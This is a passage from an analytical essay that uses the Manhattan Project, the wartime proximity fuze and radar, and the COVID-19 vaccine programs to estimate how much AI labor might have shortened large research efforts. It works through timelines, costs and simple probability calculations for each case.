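Suppose five routes each have a 40 percent chance of working, and testing each one takes 18 months. These figures are invented, but they give a sense of what Conant gained by pursuing the routes in parallel. If the routes are independent, the chance that all five fail is 0.6⁵, or about 8 percent. A program that tries them all at once therefore has about a 92 percent chance of at least one success after 18 months.

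A program that tries one route at a time needs 1 ÷ 0.4 = 2.5 attempts on average, which takes 45 months. (This assumes there is always another route to try. With only five, the program fails 8 percent of the time and takes about 37 months on average when it succeeds.) The parallel program therefore pays for five attempts instead of an average of 2.5, and finishes 27 months sooner. In 1942 the trade looked worthwhile because the Americans feared that Germany was ahead.

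The 92 percent figure falls quickly if the routes share a cause of failure. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance of a problem that would defeat all five routes, and each would otherwise have an 80 percent chance of working. Each route's overall chance is still 40 percent, but the chance that at least one works is now just under 50 percent. Adding more routes would hardly help, because the shared problem would defeat them too.

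The real routes shared several problems. In July 1943, J. Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, warned that a bomb would need three times as much fissile material as previously estimated. That made every plant too small at once, and the Army doubled the size of Y-12 in response. The plants also competed for the same skilled workers and scarce equipment, and they came to depend on each other. When K-25's engineers couldn't make a crucial part, Y-12 faced having to process much weaker material from K-25 than Y-12's designers had expected, which meant rebuilding some of Y-12's equipment.

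But the plants' dependence on each other also had a benefit that the simple arithmetic leaves out, because a route that only partly succeeded could still contribute. By early 1945, the thermal diffusion plant and K-25 were each enriching uranium a little, and Y-12 was completing the enrichment. An officer at Oak Ridge worked out a complicated schedule for feeding material from plant to plant. At least two of the three plants would probably have counted as failures in 1944 if they had been judged as separate routes to a bomb.

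### Building before the pilot plants had run

Smyth's official account of the project, *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, quotes a memorandum Bush wrote after a meeting in December 1941. The officials in charge wanted the basic physics, the engineering plans and the pilot plants to go ahead together as fast as possible. Engineers run a pilot plant, a small version of a factory, to find faults before they build the real one.

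Within a year, the project's leaders decided that even this was too slow. General Leslie Groves, an Army engineer who had overseen the Pentagon's construction, took charge in September 1942. Within two days he had secured the Tennessee site, which his predecessor had put off buying to study it further. In November, the committee overseeing him decided to take gaseous diffusion, electromagnetic separation and the plutonium reactor straight to full-size plants. DuPont, which was to build the reactors, still insisted on a small one at Oak Ridge, called X-10.

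On December 1, 1942, Groves told DuPont to start design and construction. The next day in Chicago, the physicist Enrico Fermi and his team achieved the first self-sustaining chain reaction, at a power of half a watt. The Department of Energy's *B Reactor* lists the design power of the first Hanford reactor, called B, as 250,000 kilowatts, 500 million times the power of Fermi's reaction.

Construction of the B reactor at Hanford began before its pilot, X-10 at Oak Ridge, first ran on November 4, 1943. Sources disagree about the start date. The Department of Energy (2020) gives October 1943, while the American Society of Civil Engineers' *Hanford B Reactor* gives June 7 and adds that most of the research behind the design was barely a year old. The pilot was still useful, because when chemists at Oak Ridge found that one step in their method for extracting plutonium worked badly, Hanford switched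 to a better one.

Y-12 had no pilot plant. Workers broke ground in February 1943, a month before the engineers settled the design. When operators started the first units that fall, vacuum tanks leaked, welds failed, and rust and sediment in the cooling oil short-circuited the magnets. Groves shut the first unit down in December and sent the magnet coils back to the manufacturer. The first four units didn't run together until April 1944, four months late.

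Skipping the pilot stage probably still saved time. DuPont took about nine months to build X-10. If a pilot version of Y-12 had taken a similar time, waiting for it would have taken longer than the four months the Army lost to repairs. The comparison is rough because the two plants had little in common.

Groves took a bigger risk at K-25. He had contractors start on a half-mile-long building before anyone could make the barrier, a metal membrane with millions of tiny holes per square inch that was meant to separate uranium isotopes. Without a working barrier, most of the plant would have been useless.

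Faster design work would have helped at times. At Y-12, engineers couldn't produce blueprints fast enough to keep up with the builders. At Hanford, DuPont had to stop work on the plutonium extraction plants in the summer of 1943 because it was short of workers and final blueprints. AI labor could have supplied the blueprints, but not the workers or the copper for Y-12's magnets. Copper was so scarce that the Army borrowed almost 15,000 tons of silver from the Treasury to use instead.

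Thermal diffusion is a better example of time that clearer thinking might have saved. Reviewers had compared it with the other methods for doing all of the uranium enrichment, and it looked too slow. The physicist Philip Abelson kept working on it for the Navy, but President Roosevelt had told the Army to keep the Navy out of the bomb project, and Groves wasn't following Abelson's progress. In April 1944, Oppenheimer wrote to Groves suggesting that Abelson's slightly enriched uranium could be fed into Y-12. Groves gave a contractor 90 days to get a plant running with 2,142 separating columns, compared with 100 in Abelson's plant.

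Using the method as a first stage doesn't seem to have required any new discovery, so someone who knew about both programs might have thought of it a year earlier. But few people knew about both. Because of the project's secrecy rules, Conant was the only scientist able to judge the data from all its research centers, so additional thinkers would have needed permission to see the data. An earlier plant would also have needed its own steam supply, because the real one used steam from the nearly finished K-25 power station.

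### Where the money went

The bomb laboratory accounted for only a small part of the project's cost. Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* gives these totals through the end of 1945, in dollars of the time.

| Site or purpose | Cost in millions of dollars | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Oak Ridge: gaseous diffusion plant (K-25) | 512 | 27% |
| Oak Ridge: electromagnetic plant (Y-12) | 478 | 25% |
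| Oak Ridge: thermal diffusion plant | 16 | 1% |
| Oak Ridge: headquarters, utilities and laboratories | 183 | 10% |
| Hanford | 390 | 21% |
| Special operating materials | 103 | 5% |
| Los Alamos | 74 | 4% |
| Other research and development | 70 | 4% |
| Government overhead | 37 | 2% |
| Heavy water plants | 27 | 1% |
| Total | 1,890 | 100% |

Oak Ridge cost 16 times as much as Los Alamos, and Hanford cost five times as much. Los Alamos and the research done elsewhere together made up only about 8 percent of the total cost. Los Alamos also employed a small share of the project's workers, a couple of thousand at most, and barely registers on a graph of the workforce in the history blog Restricted Data (2013).

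Money is only a rough guide to time, because a small laboratory can hold up an expensive factory, but the costs do help estimate what better foresight would have been worth. Hanford supplied the plutonium for the first test and for one of the two bombs dropped on Japan. The three uranium plants at Oak Ridge, which together cost about $1 billion, supplied the uranium for the other bomb. The two kinds of bomb were ready within a few weeks of each other. Somebody who knew in 1942 that the Hanford route would work could have saved that billion dollars, and perhaps some time if the freed workers and materials had sped up Hanford.

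### Thirty-one months to the first test

The first test, code-named Trinity, depended on Hanford. The following breakdown of the time to the test is approximate and treats October 1943 as the start of reactor construction.

| Stage | Months |
|---|---|
| From Groves's order to DuPont (December 1, 1942) to the start of reactor construction (October 1943) | 10 |
| To the loading of the first fuel (September 13, 1944) | 11 |
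| To the first plutonium delivery at Los Alamos (February 2, 1945) | 5 |
| To the first large deliveries (May 1945) | 3 |
| To the Trinity test (July 16, 1945) | 2.5 |
| Total | 31.5 |

If the first ten months had all been desk work, and AI labor had done it ten times faster, the project would have taken 22.5 months instead of 31.5, making it 1.4 times as fast. This overestimates the gain, because the Army spent part of those ten months buying land and preparing Hanford for thousands of construction workers.

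To come close to a tenfold gain, AI labor would also have had to shorten the next two stages a great deal. Better designs and fewer mistakes might have shortened construction somewhat. The uranium then had to spend weeks in the reactor while plutonium built up, and several more weeks in storage until its radioactivity had fallen enough for the next step. More thinking would not have sped up either process, although a different reactor design might have.

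In December 1942, Bush told Roosevelt that bombs might be ready in the first half of 1945. The Trinity test took place sixteen days after that period ended, though very little in between had gone to plan.

### Los Alamos changes course in July 1944

Los Alamos had planned to use the same simple approach for uranium and plutonium. It gave low priority to a more difficult alternative for plutonium because, according to the Department of Energy, the first approach seemed so practical. Seaborg had warned that too much plutonium-240 could make the simple approach unworkable. Some plutonium turns into this heavier form when it stays in a reactor and absorbs extra neutrons.

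In the spring of 1944, X-10 began supplying Los Alamos with reactor-made plutonium. Measurements confirmed that it contained plutonium-240, and on July 17 the project's leaders gave up the simple approach for plutonium. Without the alternative, the plutonium made at Hanford would have been useless for the war. Oppenheimer reorganized the laboratory that month and assigned two divisions to make the alternative work. Conant later moved as many scientists as he could spare from Chicago and Oak Ridge to help.

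Theory had predicted the effect, but apparently not how large it would be. Finding that out required measuring plutonium made in a reactor. That measurement alone made X-10 worth its cost. Hanford didn't deliver plutonium until February 1945, and if Los Alamos had learned of the problem only then, it would have lost more than six months.

Seaborg's warning was a reason to put more people on the alternative in 1943, and a second design team would have been cheap for a project that was building duplicate plants at half a billion dollars each. But large deliveries of plutonium didn't begin until May 1945, two months after the laboratory approved the new design, so a design finished a year earlier would have had to wait for the same plutonium. The extra work could have saved at most the two and a half months between May and the test, and the chemists and metalworkers at Los Alamos needed some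 of that time to process the plutonium.

Theorists probably couldn't have got far ahead of the experiments either. According to R&D Today's summary of a 2019 article by Thomas Gillier and Sylvain Lenfle, the first crude tests led to new hypotheses, theory and experiments all at once, and it was nearly impossible to say which came first.

### The Hanford reactor that stopped

Operators started the B reactor just after midnight on September 27, 1944. For about three hours it ran at a higher power than any earlier reactor. Then the power began to fall, and by the evening of the 28th the reactor had stopped. The next morning it started again, reached the previous day's level and then lost power again.

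Crawford Greenewalt of DuPont plotted the readings and recognized the pattern of radioactive decay. In the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *The Control Room*, he recalls going to bed at two or three in the morning and waking to find that his colleagues had solved the problem. The physicist John Wheeler worked out that the running reactor was producing xenon, which absorbs the neutrons that keep the reaction going. Fermi calculated that more fuel would overcome this effect.

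The reactor had room for more fuel. According to one Hanford veteran, the story was that Fermi had said 1,500 fuel tubes would be enough. DuPont had put in 2,004, mainly because an engineer named George Graves insisted on spares in case the physicists had missed something. Some scientists had complained that the company was too cautious. With the extra tubes loaded, the reactor was running smoothly by November. Bankoff (2004), in *Notes on Hanford Reactor Start-Up*, complains that well-known histories omit or play down the contributions of DuPont's engineers.

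Physicists might have caught the problem earlier. Wheeler had warned that xenon and similar elements could interfere with the reaction, according to the Los Alamos Daily Post's *How B Reactor Worked And Its Mysterious Failure*. Leona Woods Marshall, a physicist present at the startup, recalled that X-10 had already shown signs of what could have been the same problem, though nobody could prove it. X-10's original design power was only 1/250 of the B reactor's, so the effect there was presumably faint.

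A very good analyst might have found xenon in the X-10 readings. The operators would then have filled the extra tubes from the start, which would probably have saved a few weeks that fall. But the right diagnosis would not have been enough if the reactor had lacked those tubes. Workers had taken about seven months to assemble it, and once it had run, radiation made many of its parts impossible to repair.

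## Radar and the proximity fuze: speed where tests were quick and cheap

The physicists who developed the proximity fuze could correct their mistakes far more easily than the builders of the Hanford reactor could. They could fire a part from a gun, dig it out of a field and see what had broken, all in one day. Their fuze brought down its first enemy aircraft about 29 months after they started work.

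### A radio set inside a shell

In 1940, antiaircraft gunners relied heavily on time fuzes, which set off a shell a chosen number of seconds after firing. A shell moving at 2,000 feet per second covers 200 feet in a tenth of a second, so even a small error in the setting made it explode too far from the plane to damage it. The alternative, a contact fuze, worked only if the shell hit the plane.

A proximity fuze in a shell contains a small transmitter that sends out radio waves, and a nearby plane reflects some of them. Because the shell and the plane are moving relative to each other, the reflected waves have a slightly different frequency. The two sets of waves combine into a low-frequency signal that grows stronger as the shell approaches. About 70 feet from the plane, the signal is strong enough to trip an electronic switch, which fires the detonator.

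Devising a circuit to do this was "simple enough," according to a laboratory report reprinted in the Naval Historical Center's *Radio Proximity (VT) Fuzes*. The hard part was making it survive being fired from a gun. The circuit depended on vacuum tubes, which were glass bulbs with fine wires inside that radios used before transistors. According to Howeth's *History of Communications-Electronics in the United States Navy* (1963), the parts had to withstand 20,000 times the force of gravity, which makes a one-gram part press on its support like a 20-kilogram weight. They also had to work while spinning about 500 times a second, and the whole fuze had to fit into a space about the size of a pint milk bottle.

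### From a rooftop to a cruiser

In August 1940, Bush's committee put a group called Section T under Merle Tuve, a physicist at the Carnegie Institution in Washington. The British already had promising fuzes for bombs and rockets but thought nobody could make one tough enough for a shell before the war ended.

The National Academies Press' *Richard Brooke Roberts* says that Tuve asked his colleague Roberts one afternoon whether a glass tube could be made to withstand 22,000 times the force of gravity. That evening an old radio tube survived a test at 8,000 times the force of gravity. The next morning another tube, attached to a lead ball and dropped from the top of the cyclotron building, survived 20,000.

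The group soon moved on to guns. In *Merle Tuve* (1967), an American Institute of Physics interview, Tuve recalls firing tubes straight up from a homemade gun on a friend's farm in Virginia. The physicists listened for the thump, looked for the hole and dug up the tube.

Meanwhile, Section T tried several ways of detecting the plane, including radio, light, sound and static electricity. A fuze with a light-sensitive cell was almost finished in early 1941, but the cells failed when the shell spun, and the fuze would have worked only in daylight. That spring the group dropped everything except radio. The table shows roughly how long the rest of the work took.

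| Stage | Months |
|---|---|
| From the start (August 1940) to the first complete fuze that worked at the end of a flight (September 1941) | 13 |
| To a test in which 52 percent of fuzes worked (January 29, 1942) | 4.5 |
| To the trials against radio-controlled planes (August 12, 1942) | 6.5 |
| To the first success in combat (January 5, 1943) | 5 |
| Total | 29 |

A fuze that worked half the time was still much better than what the Navy already had, so the Navy told the Crosley Corporation, a radio manufacturer, to start pilot production at once. NavWeaps quotes one of the rules Tuve had posted in the laboratory as "Shoot at an 80 percent job; we can't afford perfection."

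The fuze still needed a lot of work before ships could use it. The engineers didn't have a satisfactory safety clock, the part that kept the shell from exploding close to the gun, until the middle of 1942. They also had to show that the fuze went off where the fragments would hit the plane, and in April they tested this by firing at a full-size target hanging from a balloon.

The August trials took place on the new cruiser USS Cleveland in Chesapeake Bay. Howeth, who was on board, writes that four bursts destroyed all three available target planes on the first day. Porter, in *Recollections on the Development of Radio-Controlled Proximity Fuzes*, also remembers three targets destroyed, but over two days and with fewer than a dozen fuzes. Full production began in September, and the following January the cruiser USS Helena used the fuze to shoot down a Japanese plane near Guadalcanal.

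### A new version every two days

Porter, who ran much of the testing, says that once Crosley was making fuzes, engineers would examine the recovered shells after a test, decide what to change and telephone the factory. Crosley made the new fuzes the next day and shipped them to Washington, where a crew loaded them into shells and fired them. Each cycle took two days, so about 180 were possible in a year.

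At first Crosley had been much slower. It told Roberts that a change would take two weeks, with new blueprints and seven approvals. On the assembly line, he found that the workers only needed a different basket of parts. At two weeks per round, Crosley could have completed only 26 rounds a year. Cutting the paperwork made the work much faster without requiring better ideas about fuzes.

The tests were also cheap enough to run in large numbers. Even at the 1942 price of $732 each, 20 fuzes cost less than $15,000. At the busiest times, crews fired and recovered more than 600 rounds a day, including checks on factory output. They used 5 or 20 rounds for a first trial and up to 100 when they needed reliable figures. If a fuze works half the time, 20 rounds will usually give between 8 and 12 successes, which is enough to spot a serious fault. Telling a small improvement from luck takes many more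 rounds.

With so many results coming in, extra designers had plenty to do. Some worked on the brittle glass, others on the battery or on vibrations in the tube's wires. At Dahlgren, the Navy's proving ground in Virginia, early fuzes kept exploding too soon. Engineers traced much of the trouble to a tube with two heated wires, which produced a false signal when they vibrated together. They switched to a tube with one heated wire.

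Theory helped too. Raymond Mindlin, a stress engineer, worked out how to calculate whether a tube's inner structure would survive firing. Porter thinks this method largely solved that part of the problem. It probably saved many test shots, and AI labor might do this kind of work well.

How much time faster thinking saves depends on how long each test takes. As a made-up example, suppose a device needs 12 rounds of design and testing, with two weeks of design work in each round.

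| Length of each test | Total time | Total time if design is 10 times faster | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 180 days | 29 days | 6.3 times |
| 6 months | 6.4 years | 6 years | 1.07 times |

The faster designers finish in a month with one-day tests, but spend almost all their time waiting when each test takes six months. If better thinking instead halved the number of rounds, it would save about three years with the slow test and only three months with the quick one. This supports MacAskill and Moorhouse's argument that good experimental design is most valuable when experiments are scarce. It also means that the fuze program is weak evidence about slow research, because its designers could find and fix wrong guesses quickly.

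Some tests of the fuze were slow. Its dry batteries ran down after several months in tropical storage, a fault that firing fresh fuzes couldn't reveal. Engineers knew early that storage life would be a problem, but fuzes for the Navy's main antiaircraft gun didn't get a longer-lasting battery until about May 1944. The postwar report reprinted by the Naval Historical Center still listed short storage life as the main weakness of the Navy's fuzes, by then because moisture damaged the circuits.

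A quick test could also mislead. The safety device in a British version of the fuze passed its tests but failed in use, because the test equipment had spun it faster than the guns did. The engineers then changed both the device and the test.

### Five companies set to work on the same tube

The Navy needed tubes that could survive being fired from a gun and that factories could make by the million. Between 1940 and 1942, Section T had five companies work on rugged tubes, and all five produced designs that survived firing and worked in fuzes. Tuve described the companies' attempts to manufacture them in a letter of September 1944, printed in *APL and the VT Fuze* (1962).

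| What happened | Most tubes per day |
|---|---|
| The company never got past laboratory quantities, despite two years of expensive pilot production | none in quantity |
| The company made tubes steadily from early 1941, but they saw only limited use as substitutes | 4,000 |
| The company stayed in production until early 1944, but its design was unsuited to fast production | 20,000 |
| The company became the main supplier | 260,000 |
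| The company made two million tubes of poor quality and stopped in early 1943 | not stated |

Tuve concluded that "some design factors unpredictably limit production." Firing a few handmade tubes showed whether a design was strong enough, but not how fast ordinary workers would assemble it or how much their tubes would vary. Section T could find that out only by paying a company to set up a production line and run it for months.

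The head of Raytheon, one of the tube makers, had warned Tuve that the company threw away the first $100,000 or $200,000 worth of any new tube, because technicians made mistakes until the work became routine.

If Section T had relied on a single company, the program could easily have stalled. The basic circuit seems to have needed four tubes, so 20,000 tubes a day would have supplied at most 5,000 fuzes. By the end of 1944, the factories were making more than 40,000 fuzes a day.

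Tuve may have exaggerated a little in calling the result unpredictable. Howeth writes that only Sylvania combined quality with quantity, so it was presumably the main supplier in the table. Porter recalls that Roger Wise of Sylvania required the tube to be easy to mass-produce, as well as strong and electrically sound. That suggests better design work could have prevented some of the failures. But Sylvania joined only in the fall of 1941, when other companies had been making trial tubes for about a year, and Wise may have learned from their problems. In 1940, Tuve had no good way to know which company would succeed.

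The Navy also took a large financial risk. Allard writes in *The Development of the Radio Proximity Fuze* that Admiral George Hussey "went out on a limb" for the first production contract, worth $85 million, which is more than Los Alamos cost through the end of 1945. Kolakowski, in *Naval Proving Ground at Dahlgren and the Hidden History*, dates the decision to between the Cleveland trials and the arrival of the first fuzes in the Pacific. The dates are a little uncertain, since Howeth puts all the fuze contracts for 1942 at only $60 million. Either way, the Navy ordered fuzes in bulk before any ship had used one in battle, and the early production runs had many faults.

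Factories made about 22 million fuzes by the end of the war, more than half of them in the last seven and a half months. Although engineers could test a fuze in a day, large-scale production took years to build up. The fuzes cost about $1 billion in total, more than half the cost of the Manhattan Project, and the price of each fell from $732 to $18.

### The magnetron and the laboratory at MIT

Radar sends out short bursts of radio waves and times the echoes from planes or ships. British coastal stations used wavelengths of 10 meters or more in 1939, which required very large antennas. With a wavelength of about 10 centimeters, an antenna small enough for a plane or a small ship could produce a narrow beam and a much clearer picture. But in 1940 an American committee looked for a transmitter powerful enough to work at such short wavelengths and couldn't find one, according to MIT Lincoln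 Laboratory.

John Randall and Henry Boot of the University of Birmingham solved this problem with the cavity magnetron, a tube in which a magnet makes electrons circle past cavities in a copper block, producing strong radio waves. They worked out the basic design in one afternoon in November 1939, according to *The Invention of the Cavity Magnetron and its Introduction into Canada* (Redhead, 2001). They didn't have a working tube until February 21, 1940, because they lacked facilities and were moving to a new laboratory.

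After that, testing was quick because engineers could switch on a new tube and measure its power right away. The British company GEC reached 5 kilowatts in short pulses by July 1, 10 kilowatts in August and as much as 100 kilowatts in September. One of the changes behind this rise, a different coating on the part that gives off electrons, came partly from a French tube a visitor had brought from Paris in May.

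In September 1940, a British mission led by the scientist Henry Tizard took a magnetron to the United States, hoping for help with production. Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, wrote in his diary that Alfred Loomis, who ran the American microwave committee, thought the Americans could now start "two years ahead of where we were." If Loomis was right, two physicists' idea had saved the United States two years. Bell Telephone Laboratories first ran the tube on October 6 and delivered five copies by December 2.

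The copies went to the new Radiation Laboratory at MIT, where the government concentrated its work on microwave radar. About 20 physicists had joined by December 1, and that month they were testing a crude radar on an MIT roof. They could find targets quickly. In one project, according to Military Wiki, a friend of the team flew his light plane around the area while a camera fixed to a gun turret recorded whether the radar was following him.

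The time from a first set to use in the field varied a lot. The Malvern Radar and Technology History Society (2024) reports that a British set on land detected a submarine 11 kilometers away in September 1940, and that the Royal Navy began trials of its Type 271 radar on the corvette HMS Orchis in March 1941. The Navy declared the set operational in May, eight months after the test on land, but had only about thirty in use by October.

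The SCR-584, a radar for aiming antiaircraft guns, took much longer. It could follow a plane automatically from the MIT roof in May 1941, as its developer Lee Davenport recalled in the Greenwich Sentinel. Army engineers then had to redesign it to military specifications, and companies had to build it in quantity. According to the American Physical Society, it was first used in battle at Anzio, Italy, in 1944, more than two and a half years after the rooftop test.

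The online article *SCR 584 radar* says the first unit arrived in May 1943 and attributes the delay after that to bureaucracy. Some of the delay was probably ordinary testing, since the first production sets were still going through approval tests in August, according to an Army laboratory report reproduced by InfoAge. AI labor might have helped with the redesign but couldn't have built the sets.

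### How much was already known

Neither device required new physics. Inventors in several countries had proposed proximity fuzes before 1940, and some held patents. In 1927, Tuve had noticed that planes landing near Washington, 15 or 20 miles away, disturbed the radio signals he was using to measure the upper atmosphere. Section T could therefore start testing tubes almost at once, while the bomb project first had to find out whether a chain reaction was possible.

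But known physics can't explain all the speed. German engineers began work on proximity fuzes in the early 1930s and hadn't finished when the war ended. Allard, a naval historian, blames poor organization and a lack of urgency rather than a lack of scientific ability. In the United States, the National Bureau of Standards demonstrated the principle of a radio fuze for bombs and rockets in February 1941, but the military didn't use these fuzes widely until near the end of the war. According to NIST's *Radio Proximity Fuzes*, the engineers had to design new parts and test-fired nearly 24,000 rockets.

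The magnetron is a better example for optimists about AI. An American engineer had patented a version with four cavities in the 1930s, and a Dutch researcher had published much of the theory in 1935. Randall and Boot almost certainly didn't know about the earlier cavity designs. Someone who had read everything and was looking for a powerful source of short waves might have reached their design several years sooner.

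Japan's experience shows why that might not have been enough to produce radar sooner. By 1939, the Japan Radio Company had an eight-cavity magnetron that gave 500 watts at 10 centimeters, slightly more than Randall and Boot's first tube produced. In 1941 it built a prototype much like the first British production models. It never made that tube in large numbers because it lacked the material for the magnets and the factories to build it.

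## Where the COVID-19 vaccine programs saved their months

Like the magnetron, Moderna's COVID-19 vaccine took very little time to design. Chinese scientists published the genetic sequence of the virus on January 10, 2020. By January 13, Moderna and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) had settled the vaccine's sequence, according to *The immunology of SARS-CoV-2 infections and vaccines*. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorized the vaccine on December 18, 343 days after the virus's sequence was published, so the design took about 1 percent of that time.

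### From the sequence to authorization

| Step | Moderna | Days since previous step | Pfizer/BioNTech | Usual practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design | January 13 | 3 | Within days of the sequence | Researchers first have to find a target and a suitable type of vaccine |
| First trial in people | March 16 | 63 | April | Follows the animal studies |
| Second trial | May 29 | 74 | Combined with the other trials | Follows the first trial |
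| Large final trial | July 27 | 59 | July 27 | Follows months of review |
| US authorization | December 18 | 144 | December 11 | Full license, often after ten years or more |

Medical reviews such as *Potential of Immune-Related Therapy in COVID-19* and *Recent Update of COVID-19 Vaccines* give the trial dates, and GAO's *COVID-19* (2021) gives the authorization dates. *How New Models of Vaccine Development for COVID-19* puts the previous record for developing a vaccine at four years, set by a mumps vaccine licensed in 1967.

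If AI labor had done everything before Moderna's first human dose ten times faster, those 66 days would have shrunk to about 7. Authorization would have come around October 20 instead of December 18, making the whole project only 1.2 times as fast. Even this estimate is generous, because the 66 days included physical work such as making the first doses. *mRNA vaccines for COVID-19* reports that Moderna delivered those doses 42 days after the sequence appeared.

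Human trials and review took the other 277 days. The longest stretch ran from the start of the final trial to authorization and included a wait for enough volunteers to fall ill.

### Decades of earlier work

Moderna could design its vaccine in three days because other people had already solved most of the problem. An mRNA vaccine carries instructions in a tiny particle of fat, and the recipient's cells follow them to make a piece of the virus for the immune system to recognize. For a new virus, a company can change the instructions and keep most of the rest. GAO says that not having to grow the virus saved time and avoided a safety problem.

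They also knew which piece of the virus to use. Coronaviruses use a spike protein to enter cells. Researchers had studied this protein since the 2003 SARS outbreak, and later in the related virus that causes MERS. The spike changes shape as the virus enters a cell, and a vaccine works better if it exposes the immune system to the earlier shape. In 2017, a team that included NIH scientists reported that changing two amino acids in the MERS spike held it in that shape. Moderna's vaccine carries the instructions for a spike stabilized in the same way, according to *SARS-CoV-2*.

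The mRNA method was older still. *mRNA-based vaccines and therapeutics* dates the first evidence that it could work against influenza to experiments on mice in 1993. Researchers then had to keep mRNA from breaking down, get cells to make more protein from it and find a way to deliver it. The Defense Department's research agency gave Moderna a grant of up to $24.6 million in 2013, and Pfizer and BioNTech began working together on influenza vaccines in 2018. *Lipid Nanoparticle Delivery Systems to Enable mRNA-Based Therapeutics* notes that the German company CureVac reported early human results in January 2020 for a rabies vaccine that used the same kind of fat particle.

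This experience also saved time on safety testing. One Warp Speed company had already done more than ten animal toxicology studies of vaccines made with its method and told GAO that it didn't need a separate one for COVID-19.

The vaccines took 27 years if we count from 1993. Eleven months is how long a well-prepared company took to turn a known method into a product, not how long the science took. AI labor might have saved far more time before 2020 than during it, because some of the obstacles were problems in chemistry and biology that better ideas could have solved sooner. But it's much harder to work out where the 27 years went than where the 343 days went. Some of the time went to experiments, and some was probably lost to neglect. After a decade of disappointing results with DNA vaccines, some scientists doubted that mRNA would ever be practical.

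Even in 2020, a quick vaccine design was not necessarily the best one. BioNTech made four candidates, some with instructions for the whole spike protein and some for only part of it, and began testing them in people that spring. BioNTech and Pfizer chose one of the whole-spike versions for the final trial.

### How Warp Speed spent its money

In *Operation Warp Speed: A View From the Inside* (2022), Carlo de Notaristefani, a retired drug executive who coordinated manufacturing for the program, describes an early disagreement over how many vaccines to support. Some advisers wanted as many as possible. Others wanted only a few, so that the staff could give each one enough attention. The second group won, and the program chose three types of vaccine and two companies for each.

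| Company | Type | First order for 100 million doses | Progress by late March 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pfizer/BioNTech | mRNA | $1.95 billion | US authorization on December 11 |
| Moderna | mRNA | $1.2 billion | US authorization on December 18 |
| Janssen | Viral vector | $1 billion | US authorization on February 27 |
| AstraZeneca | Viral vector | $1.2 billion | Final trial results, but no US application |
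| Novavax | Protein | $1.6 billion | Final trial results from Britain only |
| Sanofi/GSK | Protein | $1.8 billion | Second-stage trial just starting |

A viral vector vaccine uses a harmless altered virus to carry the instructions for the spike into cells. A protein vaccine contains the spike itself, with an ingredient that strengthens the immune response.

D'Souza and Snyder, in *Can Operation Warp Speed Serve as a Model for Accelerating Innovations*, use estimates by the economist Susan Athey and colleagues to show how much it helps to mix vaccine types. Of 20 leading candidates worldwide, the best four each had an estimated 29 percent chance of success. If their failures had been independent, the chance of at least one success would have been 1 − 0.71⁴, or 75 percent. But three of the four used killed virus and might all have failed for the same reason, which lowered the chance to 63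 percent. Replacing one of those three with an mRNA vaccine raised it to 66 percent, although the mRNA vaccine had only a 22 percent chance of success. Athey and others had publicly urged the government to go much further and spend $70 billion on 15 to 20 candidates.

The government paid the companies in two main ways. Pfizer would receive $19.50 for each dose it delivered, but only after the FDA authorized its vaccine. Moderna received $430 million for development in April 2020, a month before Warp Speed began, and then a production contract at $12.25 a dose. It could collect much of that money by meeting milestones, even if the FDA never authorized its vaccine. It would get an extra $3 a dose if authorization came by the end of January 2021.

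Economists call payment for attempts "push" funding and payment for success "pull" funding. D'Souza and Snyder compare the two with an invented example. Five companies have chances of success of 50, 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent, and each must spend $1 billion to try. With push funding, the government pays all five companies' costs, or $5 billion. With pull funding, the prize must be $10 billion to attract the weakest company, which has only a one in ten chance of winning. The government would have to pay that prize to every company that succeeded. On average 1.5 companies would succeed, so the government would expect to pay $15 billion.

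Push funding has its own weakness, because a company that risks none of its own money may take on a project it doesn't believe in. D'Souza and Snyder draw on work by economists who recommended covering about 85 percent of costs in advance and paying the rest only if the project succeeds. In the example, that would cost about $6.5 billion.

The factories were harder to arrange than the contracts. According to de Notaristefani, the United States had too little spare capacity to make viral vector and protein vaccines. The government had started two general-purpose biodefense plants years earlier, but they lacked most of their equipment and an organization to run them. Warp Speed equipped them and found three more. The five plants then handled four vaccines, and two of the plants each had to handle two. Companies could build mRNA capacity faster, and Pfizer and Moderna had already started building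 it.

The government also used the Defense Production Act, which lets it put its own orders ahead of those from a supplier's other customers. By December 2020, it had given priority ratings to 18 supply contracts. Hall and Packard (2022), in *Operation Warp Speed and the Countermeasures Acceleration Group*, say that Army engineers cut months from several construction schedules by speeding up permits and improving plans. Both men worked on the program, so they may overstate its results. When a convoy carrying ventilation equipment got stuck over Labor Day weekend, officials avoided a three-day delay by arranging permits and police escorts through four states.

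The table shows roughly where the time savings came from.

| Cause | What changed | Time saved |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier research | Companies started with a tested method and a known target | Years |
| Overlapped stages | Large trials began before the small ones had finished | About five months at one company |
| At-risk manufacturing | Companies equipped plants and made doses during the trials | Months or more in the wait for doses |
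| Priority for supplies | Suppliers and builders served the vaccine plants first | Days on some deliveries, months on some buildings |
| Fast administration | FDA staff turned a letter into formal guidance in two weeks instead of the usual year, and reviewed data as they arrived | Probably months |

These savings can't be added together, because many of the steps ran at the same time. We can roughly test one of them, the five months from the trial review that one company cut to three weeks. If Moderna had waited five months longer before its final trial, authorization would have slipped from December 2020 to about late May 2021. AI labor could have shortened such a delay only if companies and regulators had been willing to act on its analysis.

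### What a month was worth

Published estimates can help assess the case for building a single vaccine plant at risk, before anyone knows whether the vaccine works. *How New Models of Vaccine Development for COVID-19* estimates that a final trial and the factories together cost $500 million to $1.5 billion. If the plant alone costs $1.5 billion, which is probably too high, and the vaccine has the 22 percent chance of success that Athey and colleagues gave the best mRNA candidate, there is a 78 percent chance that the vaccine fails and the money is lost.

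For the value of time, D'Souza and Snyder cite a team of economists that included Athey, Juan Camilo Castillo, Michael Kremer and Snyder himself. The team estimated that having Warp Speed's capacity three months sooner would spare the United States $390 billion in harm, or $130 billion a month. Dividing that equally among the six vaccines gives about $22 billion a month for each.

| Building one plant a month early | Calculation | Amount |
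|---|---|---|
| Expected loss | 78% × $1.5 billion | $1.2 billion |
| Expected gain to the country | 22% × $22 billion | $4.8 billion |

On these figures, the early start pays for itself if it brings the doses forward by about a week. If it saves a full month, it pays for itself even if the vaccine has only about a 6 percent chance of success.

The equal split is crude because doses from a fifth successful vaccine are worth less than doses from the first. The economists likewise estimated that doubling the capacity would have raised the value of the three months from $390 billion to $560 billion, which is less than double but still far more than the factories would have cost.

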